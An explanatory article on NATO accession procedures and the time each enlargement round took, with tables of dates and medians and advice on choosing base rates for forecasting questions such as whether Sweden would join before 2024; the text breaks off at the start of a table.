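# How long countries take to join NATO and other alliances, and how to forecast accession by a deadline

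## The steps to NATO membership and what a base rate measures

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 countries in North America and Europe that have agreed to treat an armed attack on any of them as an attack on all. Twelve countries founded it in 1949, and twenty more have since joined through accession, the legal process by which a state becomes a party to a treaty that other states have already made. The European Union and other organisations also admit members by accession, under their own rules. Questions about which countries will join, and by when, appear regularly on forecasting platforms, which collect many people's probability estimates for future events, and on prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens.

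One such question was Metaculus' *Will Sweden join NATO before 2024?*, which drew 1,168 forecasters. Sweden had asked to join in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The answer was no, because Sweden became a member on 7 March 2024, a little over nine weeks after the deadline. To answer in advance, a forecaster needed to know which event counts as joining, which steps remained before it, who controlled each step, and how long such steps had taken other countries.

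A similar question from RAND, a US research organisation, was more explicit about what counts. For a "yes", the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Sweden become a full member of NATO before the NATO Summit* required an official NATO announcement that Sweden had deposited its instruments of accession with the US State Department before the summit of 11 July 2023. An instrument of accession is the signed document by which a government binds itself to a treaty. A favourable vote in the last undecided parliament or a public promise from the last undecided president would not have been enough.

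### Article 10

Under Article 10 of the North Atlantic Treaty, the members "may, by unanimous agreement, invite any other European State" to join if it can further the treaty's principles and contribute to the security of the North Atlantic area. The invited state becomes a party by depositing its instrument of accession with the US government, which is the treaty's depositary, meaning that it keeps the treaty on behalf of all the members.

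The word "may" in Article 10 leaves the members free to invite nobody. The article sets no timetable and doesn't mention applications, so a country that asks to join has no right to an answer. Because invitations must be unanimous, one member can block any candidate. NATO's guide *Enlargement and Article 10* states that countries outside the alliance have no formal say.

Article 10 doesn't specify how members should express their unanimous agreement. In practice they do it twice, first politically, when they decide to open talks with a country, and then legally, when each member ratifies, or formally approves, a short treaty that lets the country in. Months or years can pass between the two, and a government that didn't object to opening talks may still delay ratification.

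### From declared interest to invitation

A country usually starts by declaring that it wants to join. NATO may then offer it an "intensified dialogue" about membership and the reforms it would require, as it did with Ukraine in 2005 and Georgia in 2006. The next step may be the Membership Action Plan (MAP), a programme of advice and practical support that NATO launched in April 1999. A country in the MAP picks activities from a list and writes an annual programme of preparations covering politics and economics, defence, resources, the protection of secrets, and law. NATO reports on the country's progress each year.

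A country's entry into NATO's Membership Action Plan (MAP) is weak evidence about when it will join. In the plan's founding text, NATO set no timeframe for an invitation, declined to give "any guarantee of eventual membership", and stated that the programme should not be treated as a list of membership criteria. Countries can also join without going through the MAP. Czechia, Hungary and Poland received their invitations in 1997, two years before it existed, and Finland and Sweden skipped it in 2022.

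NATO set out its standards for candidates in a 1995 study. They include a working democracy with a market economy, fair treatment of minorities, a commitment to settle disputes peacefully, civilian control of the armed forces, and the ability to contribute to NATO's operations. Most of these call for judgement, and a dispute with a single member can keep out a country that meets them all. In 2008 the allies told the country now called North Macedonia that they would invite it as soon as it settled a dispute with Greece over its name. They invited it in July 2018, after the two governments reached a deal.

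The North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, decides whether to invite a country to join. Every member has a seat on the Council, which acts case by case and by consensus, often at a summit. The steps after the invitation follow a fixed order.

### From talks to signature

NATO holds accession talks with each candidate in two sessions at its headquarters in Brussels. One session covers political and military questions and confirms that the country meets the preconditions. The other covers resources, secrecy, legal matters and the share of NATO's common budget that the new member will pay, which depends on the size of its economy. The candidate's foreign minister then sends the Secretary General, NATO's top official, a letter of intent and a timetable of reforms. Unfinished reforms need not delay membership, since they may continue after the country joins.

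Talks can be very quick. The allies invited Finland and Sweden at the Madrid summit of 29–30 June 2022, and both countries completed their talks on 4 July. The allies signed the accession protocols the next day.

An accession protocol is a treaty among the existing members, and the candidate does not sign it. Sweden's has only three articles, which appear in full in the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol to the North Atlantic Treaty* (2022). It helps to take them out of order:

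- Under Article II, the protocol enters into force once the US government holds a notice of acceptance from "each of the Parties", meaning every country that belongs to NATO. The US government must tell all the members the date on which it received each notification, which is why the record of who ratified when is so complete.
- Under Article I, once the protocol is in force, the Secretary General sends Sweden an invitation to accede on behalf of all the members. Sweden becomes a party "on the date when it deposits its instrument of accession" with the US government.
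- Article III makes the English and French texts equally authentic and places the protocol in the US archives.

The three articles set no deadline for ratification, do not let a majority of members admit a candidate, and provide no provisional membership for a candidate that nearly every member has approved. The founders gave themselves an easier rule in 1949. Under Article 11, the treaty took effect once a majority of the signatories, including seven named countries, had deposited their ratifications. Today a slow parliament in any member country can keep a candidate out, whereas in 1949 a delay in one country outside those seven could not have stopped the treaty from taking effect.

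The phrase "each of the Parties" also covers countries that become members while a protocol is pending. Finland was still a candidate when the allies signed Sweden's protocol, so it did not sign. It joined NATO on 4 April 2023 and accepted Sweden's protocol the same day, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol to the North Atlantic Treaty*. Its membership raised the number of acceptances Sweden needed from 30 to 31.

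The wording of accession protocols has barely changed in four decades. In NATO's copies, Spain's 1981 protocol opens with the same Article I, and the operative articles of North Macedonia's 2019 protocol match Sweden's. In the U.S. Senate's *Protocol to the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949* (2016), the State Department described Montenegro's protocol as identical in structure to earlier ones. Differences in speed between these accessions must therefore come from politics, national procedures, or the number of members who must approve, rather than from the accession rule.

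### From ratification to deposit

Each member ratifies under its own law. In the United States two thirds of the Senate must approve, while the United Kingdom needs no formal parliamentary vote. Under the protocol, a member completes this step when the US government receives its notification, not when its legislature votes.

Türkiye was the last of the thirty NATO members to approve Finland's membership, in a parliamentary vote late on 30 March 2023. Finland joined five days later. Los Angeles Times' *Finland is on the cusp of joining NATO* (2023) lists the steps that remained after the vote: Türkiye and Hungary had to send their acceptance letters to the US government, the State Department had to notify NATO's Secretary General, he had to write to Finland, and Finland had to hand over its own document.

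The Secretary General's letter at this stage is the invitation that Article 10 refers to, although most people use the word for the political decision to open talks. Sweden therefore received two invitations, the decision in June 2022 and the letter in March 2024. Below, "invitation" means the decision to open talks. A forecast of whether a country will be "invited" by some date depends on which of the two the question's author meant.

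The candidate must also approve its own membership. This comes near the end of NATO's list of steps, but candidates can do most of the work early. Finland's parliament accepted the treaty on 1 March 2023 and its president approved accession on 23 March, when only 28 of the 30 allies had ratified (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *President of the Republic decides on Finland’s accession to Nato*, 2023). Sweden's cabinet sent its bill to the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, a year before the country joined. It needed parliament's approval before it could decide on accession (Government of Sweden, *Government has presented bill on Sweden’s membership of NATO to the Riksdag*, 2023).

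Sweden's cabinet waited until the final day, 7 March 2024, to formally decide to join. The Local's *The beginning of something new* (2024) gives an almost hourly account of that day. After Hungary deposited its ratification and the Secretary General wrote to invite Sweden, the cabinet met in Stockholm and made its decision. Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson, already in Washington, signed the accession documents shortly after four in the afternoon, Swedish time, and handed them to the US Secretary of State at 5.25. The flag was raised at NATO headquarters the following Monday, when Sweden was already a member. A well-prepared candidate therefore needs only hours once the last ally has delivered its papers, so nearly all of the uncertainty in a forecast lies in the ratifications.

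Countries customarily deposit their instruments of accession in Washington, but the treaty requires only that they deposit them with the US government. Finland handed its instrument to the US Secretary of State at NATO headquarters in Brussels, as NATO's *Relations with Finland* records.

Entry into force and deposit can also fall on different days, and careless dating confuses the two. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the first enlargement dates the accession of Greece and Türkiye to 15 February 1952, while NATO dates it to 18 February. The earlier date is most likely when the protocol entered into force, and the later one when the two countries deposited their instruments.

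### Why "time from application" does not work

NATO has no fixed application stage, so there is no standard date from which to count how long a country takes to join, and sources describe the closest thing to an application differently. On 18 May 2022 the Finnish and Swedish ambassadors handed the Secretary General what NATO (2022) called official letters of application. *Finland declares its interest to accede to NATO* (2022), from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, describes the Finnish letter as a notice of "interest to engage in talks on accession". Sweden's mission to NATO, in a post that The Local (2022) reproduced, described the letters as expressing an interest to apply. The date also varies, as The Local's account of Sweden's accession dates the country's formal request to join to 16 May.

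A two-day disagreement is harmless, but the problem is far larger for most earlier members, because years of preparation came before the invitation and any of several events could count as the start. Lithuania's president wrote to the Secretary General on 4 January 1994 to state officially that his country sought membership (Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ten Year Anniversary of Lithuania’s Aspirations to Join NATO*, 2004). Lithuania entered the MAP in 1999, received its invitation in November 2002 and joined on 29 March 2004. Its accession took about ten years from the letter, almost five from entering the MAP, or sixteen months from the invitation. Greece and Türkiye pose another difficulty, because their request of May 1951 renewed an earlier one.

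For several countries, the table lists one plausible starting point and the date they were invited to talks. The dates come from NATO chronologies, except those for Lithuania.

| Country | A possible starting point | Invitation to accession talks |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Letter to the Secretary General, 4 January 1994 | 21 November 2002 |
| North Macedonia | Entry into the MAP, 1999 | 11 July 2018 |
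| Croatia | Entry into the MAP, May 2002 | April 2008 |
| Montenegro | Offer of a place in the MAP, 4 December 2009 | 2 December 2015 |
| Finland and Sweden | Letters to the Secretary General, 18 May 2022 | 29–30 June 2022 |

The gaps run from six weeks to about nineteen years, so their average would not describe any country. They also start from different kinds of events, since a country sends a letter on its own but needs the allies' agreement to enter the MAP. The invitation and the signing of the protocol are better starting points because both are collective acts of the allies with public dates. The signing is the cleaner of the two because members can ratify from then on. Measuring from either date, however, gives no information about countries that the allies have not yet invited.

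### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. The reference class is the set of past cases the forecaster chooses as comparable. Suppose a traveller has sent off her passport for renewal and flies in four weeks. She finds twenty people who recently renewed a passport at the same office, fifteen of whom had it back within four weeks. With those twenty renewals as her reference class, the base rate is 75%. But ten of the twenty applied in June, just before the holidays, as she did, and only six of those ten got their passports in time. If she uses only the June renewals as her reference class, the base rate is 60%, although nothing about her own application has changed.

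Forecasters start from a base rate because the details of a single case rarely give them a number. A minister may sincerely say that ratification is close, but that remark doesn't show how often similar ones have come true on schedule. The past record includes delays that nobody planned for, such as early elections and unrelated quarrels between allies. Starting with a base rate also makes disagreements easier to locate, since two forecasters can argue over which past cases to count before they argue over Sweden. They then adjust the rate up or down for the particulars of the case.

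A weakness of the method is that the forecaster chooses the class, and one who already has an answer in mind can usually find a class that supports it. The choice is also a tradeoff, because a narrow class resembles the case at hand but may have only two or three examples, and broadening it adds examples that are less similar.

The right base rate for NATO accession depends on how the question is worded. All twenty countries that have joined since the founding did so through an accession protocol, and no signed protocol has ever failed, so the base rate for eventually joining from that stage is twenty out of twenty. That figure is of almost no help in forecasting whether a country will join before 2024. The relevant base rate for that question is the share of past cases that got from signature to deposit in the time available.

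Twenty also overstates the number of independent cases. The allies signed the protocols of the seven countries that joined in 2004 on the same day, and the same parliaments considered them in the same months, so the seven are close to a single observation. Counting rounds is safer, where a round is one or more countries whose protocols the allies signed together. The allies also signed Finland's and Sweden's protocols together, but the two count as separate rounds because they joined eleven months apart. That leaves ten rounds, three of them from the Cold War, when a candidate had to persuade fewer than half as many members as today.

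A reference class of past joiners is misleading for countries without an invitation, because it includes only successes. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine have all declared that they want to join, and a fair reference class for any of them has to include the other two.

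## How long each NATO accession took

The table gives four dates for each of the ten accession rounds: the invitation to talks, the signing of the protocol, the protocol's entry into force, and the deposit of the instrument of accession, which makes the candidate a member. It also gives the number of days between these dates and the number of allies that had to approve each protocol.

| Round | Allies | Invitation | Signature | Entry into force | Membership | Days, signature to entry into force | Days, signature to membership | Days, invitation to membership |
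|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece, Türkiye | 12 | 20 Sep 1951 | 17 Oct 1951 | 15 Feb 1952 | 18 Feb 1952 | 121 | 124 | 151 |
| West Germany | 14 | 22 Oct 1954 | 23 Oct 1954 | 5 May 1955 | 6 May 1955 | 194 | 195 | 196 |
| Spain | 15 | No separate date | 10 Dec 1981 | 29 May 1982 | 30 May 1982 | 170 | 171 | – |
| Czechia, Hungary, Poland | 16 | 8 Jul 1997 | 16 Dec 1997 | 4 Dec 1998 | 12 Mar 1999 | 353 | 451 | 612 |
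| Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia | 19 | 21 Nov 2002 | 26 Mar 2003 | 27 Feb 2004 | 29 Mar 2004 | 338 | 369 | 494 |
| Albania, Croatia | 26 | 3 Apr 2008 | 9 Jul 2008 | 27 Mar 2009 (Albania), 30 Mar 2009 (Croatia) | 1 Apr 2009 | 261 (Albania), 264 (Croatia) | 266 | 363 |
| Montenegro | 28 | 2 Dec 2015 | 19 May 2016 | 1 Jun 2017 | 5 Jun 2017 | 378 | 382 | 551 |
| North Macedonia | 29 | 11 Jul 2018 | 6 Feb 2019 | 19 Mar 2020 | 27 Mar 2020 | 407 | 415 | 625 |
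| Finland | 30 | 29 Jun 2022 | 5 Jul 2022 | 4 Apr 2023 | 4 Apr 2023 | 273 | 273 | 279 |
| Sweden | 31 | 29 Jun 2022 | 5 Jul 2022 | 7 Mar 2024 | 7 Mar 2024 | 611 | 611 | 617 |

The membership dates come from the Dutch Treaty Database's *North Atlantic Treaty*. The US government's list of the same title runs to 2004 and agrees with it on every accession. Signature and entry-into-force dates since 1997 come from the Dutch database's pages on the accession protocols for Poland, Lithuania, Albania, Croatia, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Finland and Sweden. The table uses Poland's protocol for all three signed in 1997 and Lithuania's for all seven signed in 2003. Earlier protocol dates come from the lists that the US government keeps as depositary.

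Summits last two or three days, so the table uses the day the allies announced each invitation. Secretary General Javier Solana (1997), in *NATO Summit*, announced the invitation to Czechia, Hungary and Poland on 8 July, the first day of the Madrid summit. Secretary General Jaap de Hoop Scheffer (2008), in *Opening remarks*, welcomed the leaders of Albania and Croatia as invitees on 3 April, the middle day of the Bucharest summit. NATO's *Madrid Summit Declaration* (2022) gives 29 June as the date of the decision to invite Finland and Sweden.

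The Cold War rounds had no invitation stage like today's. In September 1951 the North Atlantic Council agreed only to recommend that governments invite Greece and Türkiye, subject to the approval of national parliaments, according to the US State Department's *Communiqué of the Seventh Session of the North Atlantic Council*. The protocol, reproduced in full in NATO's *Resolution on the accession of Greece and Turkey* (2012), required the US government to send the invitation after every ally had accepted the protocol. Eight allies signed on 17 October and the other four on 22 October, so counting from the last signature would reduce the 121 days to 116.

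The Council approved West Germany's invitation one day and ministers signed the protocol the next. According to NATO's communiqué of the meeting, the protocol could not take effect until governments had also ratified two other agreements, one on enlarging the Brussels Treaty, a West European defence pact, and one on foreign troops in Germany. The 194 days therefore measure how long it took to ratify all three agreements. In Hansard (1981), the record of the British parliament, a minister explained that the allies signed Spain's protocol after the Spanish government indicated that it wished to be invited, and he mentioned no earlier decision to open talks. Only the seven rounds since 1997 have comparable invitation dates.

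### The gap between entry into force and membership

In eight of the ten rounds, the candidate deposited its instrument of accession within eight days of the last ally's approval. Official sources give two dates for Türkiye's accession, three days apart. The *Protocol to the North Atlantic Treaty on Accession of Greece and Turkey*, one of the US lists, confirms that these are the dates of entry into force and deposit.

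The two long gaps between the last ally's approval and accession were 98 days in 1998–99 and 31 days in 2004. All sixteen allies had approved Czechia, Hungary and Poland by 4 December 1998, but the three joined on 12 March 1999. A deadline probably explains much of the wait. At its 1997 Madrid summit, NATO aimed to admit them by the treaty's fiftieth anniversary in April 1999. The allies finished their approvals four months early, so the candidates could take their time over their own and still join 23 days before the anniversary. The three also joined on the same day, as the seven did in 2004, and when countries join together, the best prepared has to wait for the least prepared.

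Candidates that complete their own approval process early can join almost as soon as the last ally accepts. Spain's parliament began debating membership in October 1981, two months before the allies signed the protocol, according to Rodrigo Luelmo's *The accession of Spain to NATO*. Spain joined the day after the last ally accepted. The Riksdag approved Sweden's accession on 22 March 2023, according to the Swedish government's chronology, and Sweden then waited almost a year to join.

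The 1999 round took 451 days from signature to membership, the second-longest time in the table, but the allies' part, up to entry into force, took only 353. A candidate whose parliament has already voted is unlikely to repeat the other 98 days, so the full 451 is probably too long a precedent for it. Time to entry into force is the better measure of how fast the allies act, but time to membership is closer to what most forecasting questions cover.

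### Counting from the invitation

Sweden's accession took 611 days from signature, the longest on record and 160 days more than the second slowest, the 1999 round of Czechia, Hungary and Poland. Measured from invitation, North Macedonia's accession was the slowest at 625 days, followed by Sweden's at 617 and the 1999 round at 612.

The ranking changes because the early stage was so short in 2022. Getting from invitation to signature took 161 days for Czechia, Hungary and Poland, 125 for the seven, 97 for Albania and Croatia, 169 for Montenegro, 210 for North Macedonia, and six for Finland and Sweden. On the day of the invitation, Jens Stoltenberg, then Secretary General, told journalists that "so far this is the fastest accession process ever" (Fiorenza, *Ukraine conflict*). He was right about that stage, and Finland went on to complete the whole process in 279 days, the fastest since 1997,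 while Sweden took more than twice as long.

Unusually, much of North Macedonia's 210-day interval followed the timetable of the country's name agreement with Greece. NATO made full implementation of that agreement a condition for completing accession. The allies signed the protocol on 6 February 2019, and the country's new name became official nine days later.

When the allies have announced a target date for signing accession protocols, they have met it. At Madrid in 1997 they aimed to sign in December, and they signed on 16 December. In 2002 they planned to sign by the end of March 2003, according to *Summit of ‘decisions, not declarations’ stresses common interests of EU and Alliance* (Abbott, 2002), and they signed on 26 March. In 2008 they set a target of the end of July, according to NATO (2011), and signed on 9 July. Three cases are a small sample, but they suggest that a forecaster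 should trust an announced signing date over the average of past intervals.

The allies' targets for ratification were mostly looser. The exception was the 1997 goal of membership by April 1999, which they met. In 2002 NATO expected the seven invited countries to join in 2004, and they did. In 2008 the allies planned only to ratify "without delay", and Albania and Croatia joined within nine months of signature. In 2022 Stoltenberg expected ratification "as soon as possible", but Sweden, one of the two candidates, joined twenty months after signature.

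### Typical durations

The median is the middle value when the rounds are ordered by length, or the midpoint of the middle two if there is an even number of rounds. Albania and Croatia count as one round, and the calculation uses Croatia's 264 days because its protocol took effect later.

| Rounds | Median days, signature to entry into force | Median days, signature to membership | Median days, invitation to membership |
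|---|---|---|---|
| Three Cold War rounds | 170 | 171 | – |
| Seven since 1997 | 353 | 382 | 551 |
| All ten | 306 | 321 | – |

The figures for all ten rounds are the least useful because they combine two different groups. Every Cold War protocol took effect in under 200 days, and every one since has taken at least 261. The overall median of 306 days does not describe either group. The seven rounds since the Cold War are a better reference class for a country that NATO might admit in the coming years.

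Among those seven, the typical protocol took almost a year to enter into force, and the typical candidate joined a little over a year after signature. Two rounds were complete within a year of signature and six within fifteen months. Sweden took longer, which is why the median is preferable to the mean. Leaving Sweden out lowers the mean time to entry into force from 375 days to 336, but the median only from 353 to 346.

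Since 1997, the median time from invitation to membership has been 551 days. The median was 125 days from invitation to signature and 382 days from signature to membership, which add up to 507. The sum differs from the overall median because a different round is the median at each stage, so forecasters who want the total time should measure it directly.

### Alliance size and speed

The time from signature to entry into force was 121 days for Greece and Türkiye, which twelve allies had to approve, and 611 days for Sweden, which thirty-one had to approve. It seems natural that the process would take longer with more allies, since each new member is one more government that can be slow. A straight line fitted to the ten rounds slopes upwards by about thirteen days for each additional ally.

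Sweden accounts for a good part of that slope. Without Sweden, the line rises by about nine days per ally. For the six rounds from 1997 to Finland's, the line is nearly flat, falling by about one day per ally. Finland's protocol needed approval from 30 allies, compared with 16 for Poland's, but took effect 80 days faster.

The biggest lasting change came between 1982 and 1998, when the time for accession protocols to enter into force doubled, from 170 days for Spain to 353 for Czechia, Hungary and Poland. Alliance size cannot explain the increase, because the only new member in that period was Spain, which approved the 1998 accessions in July, more than four months before the last ally did.

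A difference in urgency is a more plausible explanation. NATO says strategic considerations were at the forefront of the Cold War enlargements, and Rodrigo Luelmo describes the allies as fast-tracking Spain's application. In 1997, the allies gave themselves almost sixteen months from signature to the anniversary, so their parliaments had little reason to vote in the first six. The 2022 approvals also fit this explanation. With a war under way in Europe, 28 of the 30 allies approved both Finland and Sweden within 101 days of signature, whereas collecting twelve approvals took 121 days in 1951–52.

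A larger alliance may still carry a greater risk of a very long delay, because more governments could withhold approval. The record is consistent with this, but almost all of the evidence comes from Sweden's accession.

### What ten rounds cannot show

Sixteen countries have joined NATO since 1997, in seven rounds. Counting the countries separately gives a forecaster little more evidence than counting the rounds, because the seven that joined in 2004 went through the allied parliaments together and count as one observation. An election or a crowded parliamentary calendar in any one of nineteen capitals could have delayed all seven.

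Counted by country, 11 of the 16 accessions since 1997 (69%) were complete within 400 days of signature. Counted by round, 4 of 7 (57%) were. The country figure is higher largely because it counts the 2004 round seven times, once for each country that joined.

Albania and Croatia show how closely linked such cases can be. The allies signed a separate protocol for each country, but 25 of the 26 allies each notified Washington of both acceptances on the same day. Only Slovenia accepted the protocols on different days, Albania's on 3 March 2009 and Croatia's on 30 March, and the two countries still joined together. Finland and Sweden are not fully independent cases either, since 28 allies each approved both on the same date. Their two rounds therefore provide somewhat less information than those of two unrelated candidates would.

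Seven rounds would leave the typical duration uncertain even if each round since 1997 were an independent draw from the same unchanging process. Each draw would have an even chance of falling above or below the process's true median. The true median would lie between the second-shortest and second-longest observed times unless at least six of the seven draws fell on the same side of it. The chance of that is 12.5%, the same as the chance of getting at least six heads or at least six tails in seven coin tosses. So there would be an 87.5% chance that the true median time to entry into force lies between 273 and 407 days, a range of more than four months. The process has probably changed over the years, so the real uncertainty is greater.

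The effect of the alliance's size also cannot be separated from the effects of other changes over time, because each round of candidates has needed more approvals than the last and has faced a different political climate. Finland and Sweden come closest to a controlled comparison. Sweden needed one more approval and took 338 days longer, but the extra approval was Finland's and did not delay Sweden. The delay came from two governments that were slow to approve Sweden's accession.

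Sweden's accession protocol took 611 days to enter into force, and no earlier protocol had taken longer than 407. A forecaster in July 2022 who treated the longest previous case as the maximum would have been wrong by 204 days. The next candidate's protocol could also take longer than Sweden's.

Every signed protocol so far has led to accession, but this is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each round had carried a 10% risk of failing after signature, ten successes in a row would still happen about 35% of the time. With a 25% risk, they would happen about 6% of the time. The record makes a high risk of failure unlikely, but it is too short to distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 10%.

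In six of the seven rounds since 1997, the new members joined between 7 March and 4 April, but this pattern may mean nothing. In 1999 the allies were working toward the treaty's anniversary on 4 April, and a wish to mark the day may have influenced other rounds. Sweden, however, joined on 7 March 2024 because Hungary delivered its approval that morning. Anyone who searches ten rounds for patterns will find some by chance, so the time of year justifies at most a small adjustment to a forecast.

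## How each member country ratifies, and why the slowest sets the date

Every ally must accept an accession protocol under its own law, so a candidate today depends on 32 national procedures. Most of these require a parliamentary vote. According to Nezavisen's *Ratification*, a North Macedonian news report from early 2019, 27 of the 29 allies at the time put accession to a vote in parliament, with Canada and the United Kingdom the exceptions. A simple majority is enough in most countries, but the United States, Croatia and Luxembourg require two thirds.

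### Procedures in six countries

In **Canada** the government can ratify without a parliamentary vote, which lets it act quickly, though it doesn't always. According to the Canada Treaty Series, it ratified Sweden's protocol on the day the allies signed it. In 2003 it took two days to ratify the protocols for the seven countries that joined the following year. But it took 133 days for North Macedonia and 291 for Montenegro, whose protocol 19 other allies ratified faster.

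In the **United Kingdom** the government lays the protocol before Parliament for 21 sitting days, after which a minister can approve it without a vote. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Protocol to the North Atlantic Treaty*, which accompanied North Macedonia's protocol, says that no legislation was needed and that acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification, so forecasters can ignore which term an ally uses. Because only sitting days count, a text laid just before the summer may wait until autumn. Even so, the review can account for only part of the 180 to 260 days that Britain took in each of the five rounds from 1997 to 2019. In 2022 it deposited its approval of Finland and Sweden three days after signature, so ministers must have gone ahead without waiting for the 21-day review.

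The **United States** has the most demanding vote. The President sends the protocol to the Senate, the Foreign Relations Committee holds hearings and reports on it, and two thirds of the senators voting must consent before the President can ratify. The North Atlantic Treaty does not itself require a Senate vote on new members. The practice goes back to the hearings of 1949, when Secretary of State Dean Acheson told Senator Arthur Vandenberg that the President would treat each accession as a new treaty and seek the Senate's consent. Successive presidents kept that promise, as the Congressional Research Service's *NATO Enlargement* (2010) recounts.

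The Senate's two-thirds rule has never come close to stopping a candidate, and for a forecaster the Senate has mattered much more as a source of delay. It approved Greece and Türkiye by 73 votes to 2, West Germany by 76 to 2, and the seven countries of the 2004 round by 96 to 0. The 1998 vote on Czechia, Hungary and Poland was closer, at 80 to 19, but fifteen supporters would still have had to change sides to defeat it. Opponents in 1998 wanted a three-year pause before any further round and a link between NATO and EU membership. Their arguments helped to prolong the debate, which ran from 17 March to 30 April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO*.

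The **Netherlands** approves an accession by passing an ordinary act through both chambers of parliament. The allies signed Montenegro's protocol on 19 May 2016, and the lower house voted on the approval bill on 22 December (Tweede Kamer, *Stemming Goedkeuring NAVO-protocol inzake de toetreding van Montenegro*, 2016). The upper house debated the bill three months later, on 21 March 2017. Opposition hardly explains the wait, since the Socialist Party senator who opened the debate remarked that many colleagues would rather have passed the bill without one (Eerste Kamer, *Goedkeuring NAVO-protocol inzake de toetreding van Montenegro*). The king signed the act the day after the debate.

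**Türkiye** and **Hungary** have single-chamber parliaments, so their procedure is shorter than the Dutch one. Hungary's parliament approved Montenegro's accession on 13 June 2016, 25 days after the protocol was signed (Parliament of Montenegro, *Parliament of Hungary ratifies the NATO Accession Protocol for Montenegro*, 2016). Both countries later delayed Sweden's accession, though nothing in their formal steps suggested they would.

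### From the vote to the deposit

A country's ratification counts only when it deposits the formal document, although the parliament's vote usually gets the news coverage. After the vote, the head of state may have to sign the act, a gazette may have to publish it, and the foreign ministry has to prepare and deliver the document. The table shows the time between vote and deposit for ten cases with both dates available.

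| Ally | Candidate | Vote | Deposit | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Seven countries of the 2004 round | 8 May 2003 | 27 Feb 2004 | 295 |
| United States | Czechia, Hungary, Poland | 30 Apr 1998 | 20 Aug 1998 | 112 |
| United States | Albania, Croatia | 25 Sep 2008 | 1 Dec 2008 | 67 |
| Croatia | Sweden | 15 Jul 2022 | 25 Aug 2022 | 41 |
| Belgium | Montenegro | 15 Dec 2016 | 18 Jan 2017 | 34 |
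| Hungary | Montenegro | 13 Jun 2016 | 11 Jul 2016 | 28 |
| United States | West Germany | 1 Apr 1955 | 20 Apr 1955 | 19 |
| Hungary | Sweden | 26 Feb 2024 | 7 Mar 2024 | 10 |
| Türkiye | Finland | 30 Mar 2023 | 4 Apr 2023 | 5 |
| Türkiye | Sweden | 23 Jan 2024 | 26 Jan 2024 | 3 |

The source for Croatia's vote on Sweden is *Zakon o potvrđivanju protokola uz sjevernoatlantski Ugovor o pristupanju Kraljevine Švedske* (2022), published in the country's official gazette, Narodne novine. The source for the Turkish and Hungarian votes on Sweden is Finabel (2024), an organisation that promotes cooperation between European armies.

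The longest interval followed one of the quickest votes. President George W. Bush sent the seven protocols to the Senate on 10 April 2003, fifteen days after signature, and the Senate consented on 8 May. Bush did not ratify until 25 February 2004, and the US deposited its ratification two days later, according to the State Department's treaty series. A condition of the Senate's consent partly explains the delay. Bush had to certify that the new members would not raise the US share of NATO's common budgets or weaken the US's ability to meet military needs elsewhere. He signed the certificate on the day he ratified (Bush (2004), in *Message to the Senate of the United States*).

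The certificate is a single sentence and can't have taken nine months to prepare. The delay more likely happened because nobody was waiting for it. NATO expected the seven to join during 2004, and by the end of 2003 only twelve of the nineteen allies had deposited their ratifications. The American delay didn't change the date the protocols took effect, because Türkiye also deposited on 27 February 2004.

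The three shortest intervals in the table all belong to allies that were the last or second-last to act. An ally that votes early can take its time with the paperwork, but one that votes near the end has the candidate and the rest of the alliance watching. Ten cases are few, but they suggest allowing a few days to two weeks after the final vote. The American interval of 2003–04 would be a poor estimate for a last holdout.

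Official announcements can describe allies as having ratified before they have deposited their instruments. On 11 February 2004 NATO (2004) reported that all nineteen allies had ratified, while noting that their instruments still had to reach the State Department. France, Türkiye and the United States had not deposited, and Bush had not yet signed the US ratification. The protocols took effect sixteen days after the announcement. In the next round, the Croatian Foreign Ministry's *Hellenic Republic has ratified the Protocol on NATO Enlargement* declared ratification complete in all 26 allies after the Greek parliament voted. That vote took place no later than 13 March 2009, when Greece deposited, but Slovenia's acceptance of Croatia's protocol did not arrive until 30 March. A question that resolves when "all allies have ratified" can therefore have a different answer from one that resolves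 when the protocol enters into force.

### Why Montenegro's protocol took effect on 1 June 2017

An ally's approval doesn't always take effect when it is deposited. Spain was the last ally to deposit its approval of Montenegro, on 18 May 2017, and under the ordinary rule the protocol should have taken effect that day. It took effect two weeks later, on 1 June. The delay probably came from the Dutch acceptance, which reached Washington on 4 May but, according to a note in the Dutch Treaty Database, applied only "with effect as of 1 June 2017".

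The date follows from the Dutch approval act. Under its second article, the act took effect on the first day of the third month after its publication (Staatsblad's *Wet van 22 maart 2017* (2017)). The government published it on 24 March, so it took effect on 1 June. Until then, the Netherlands had no approval in force to base its acceptance on.

The clause probably came from a law on referendums. Staatsblad's *Wet raadgevend referendum* (2015) let Dutch voters demand a non-binding referendum on most new acts, including those approving treaties. They needed 10,000 requests within four weeks, then 300,000 statements of support within another six. To leave time for this, an eligible act could not take effect until eight weeks after the government had announced the king's signature. A start date at the beginning of the third month always leaves at least two months, which is longer than eight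 weeks. Parliament could exempt urgent acts from the wait, but it did not do so for the Montenegro act.

The next Dutch approval supports this explanation. Parliament repealed the referendum law in 2018 (Staatsblad, 2018). The act on North Macedonia appeared on 18 November 2019 and took effect the following day (Staatsblad, *Wet van 13 november 2019*, 2019), when the Netherlands also deposited its instrument of ratification.

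A forecaster could have foreseen the Montenegro delay, because the clause was already in the bill the government sent to parliament in 2016 (Tweede Kamer's *Voorstel van wet* (2016)). When only a few allies remain and the deadline is close, the approval acts are worth checking for a start date. The clause also meant that Spain's late deposit had no effect, since a deposit on any day up to 1 June would have led to the same outcome.

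### How much one country's speed varies

The Dutch act of 2017 passed slowly and the act of 2022 very quickly, though both went through the same two chambers. The next table shows the days from signature to deposit for eight allies in each round since 1997, calculated from the lists in the Dutch database. Türkiye and Hungary have two figures in the last column because they approved Finland and Sweden at different times.

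| Ally | 1997–98 | 2003–04 | 2008–09 | 2016–17 | 2019–20 | 2022–24 |
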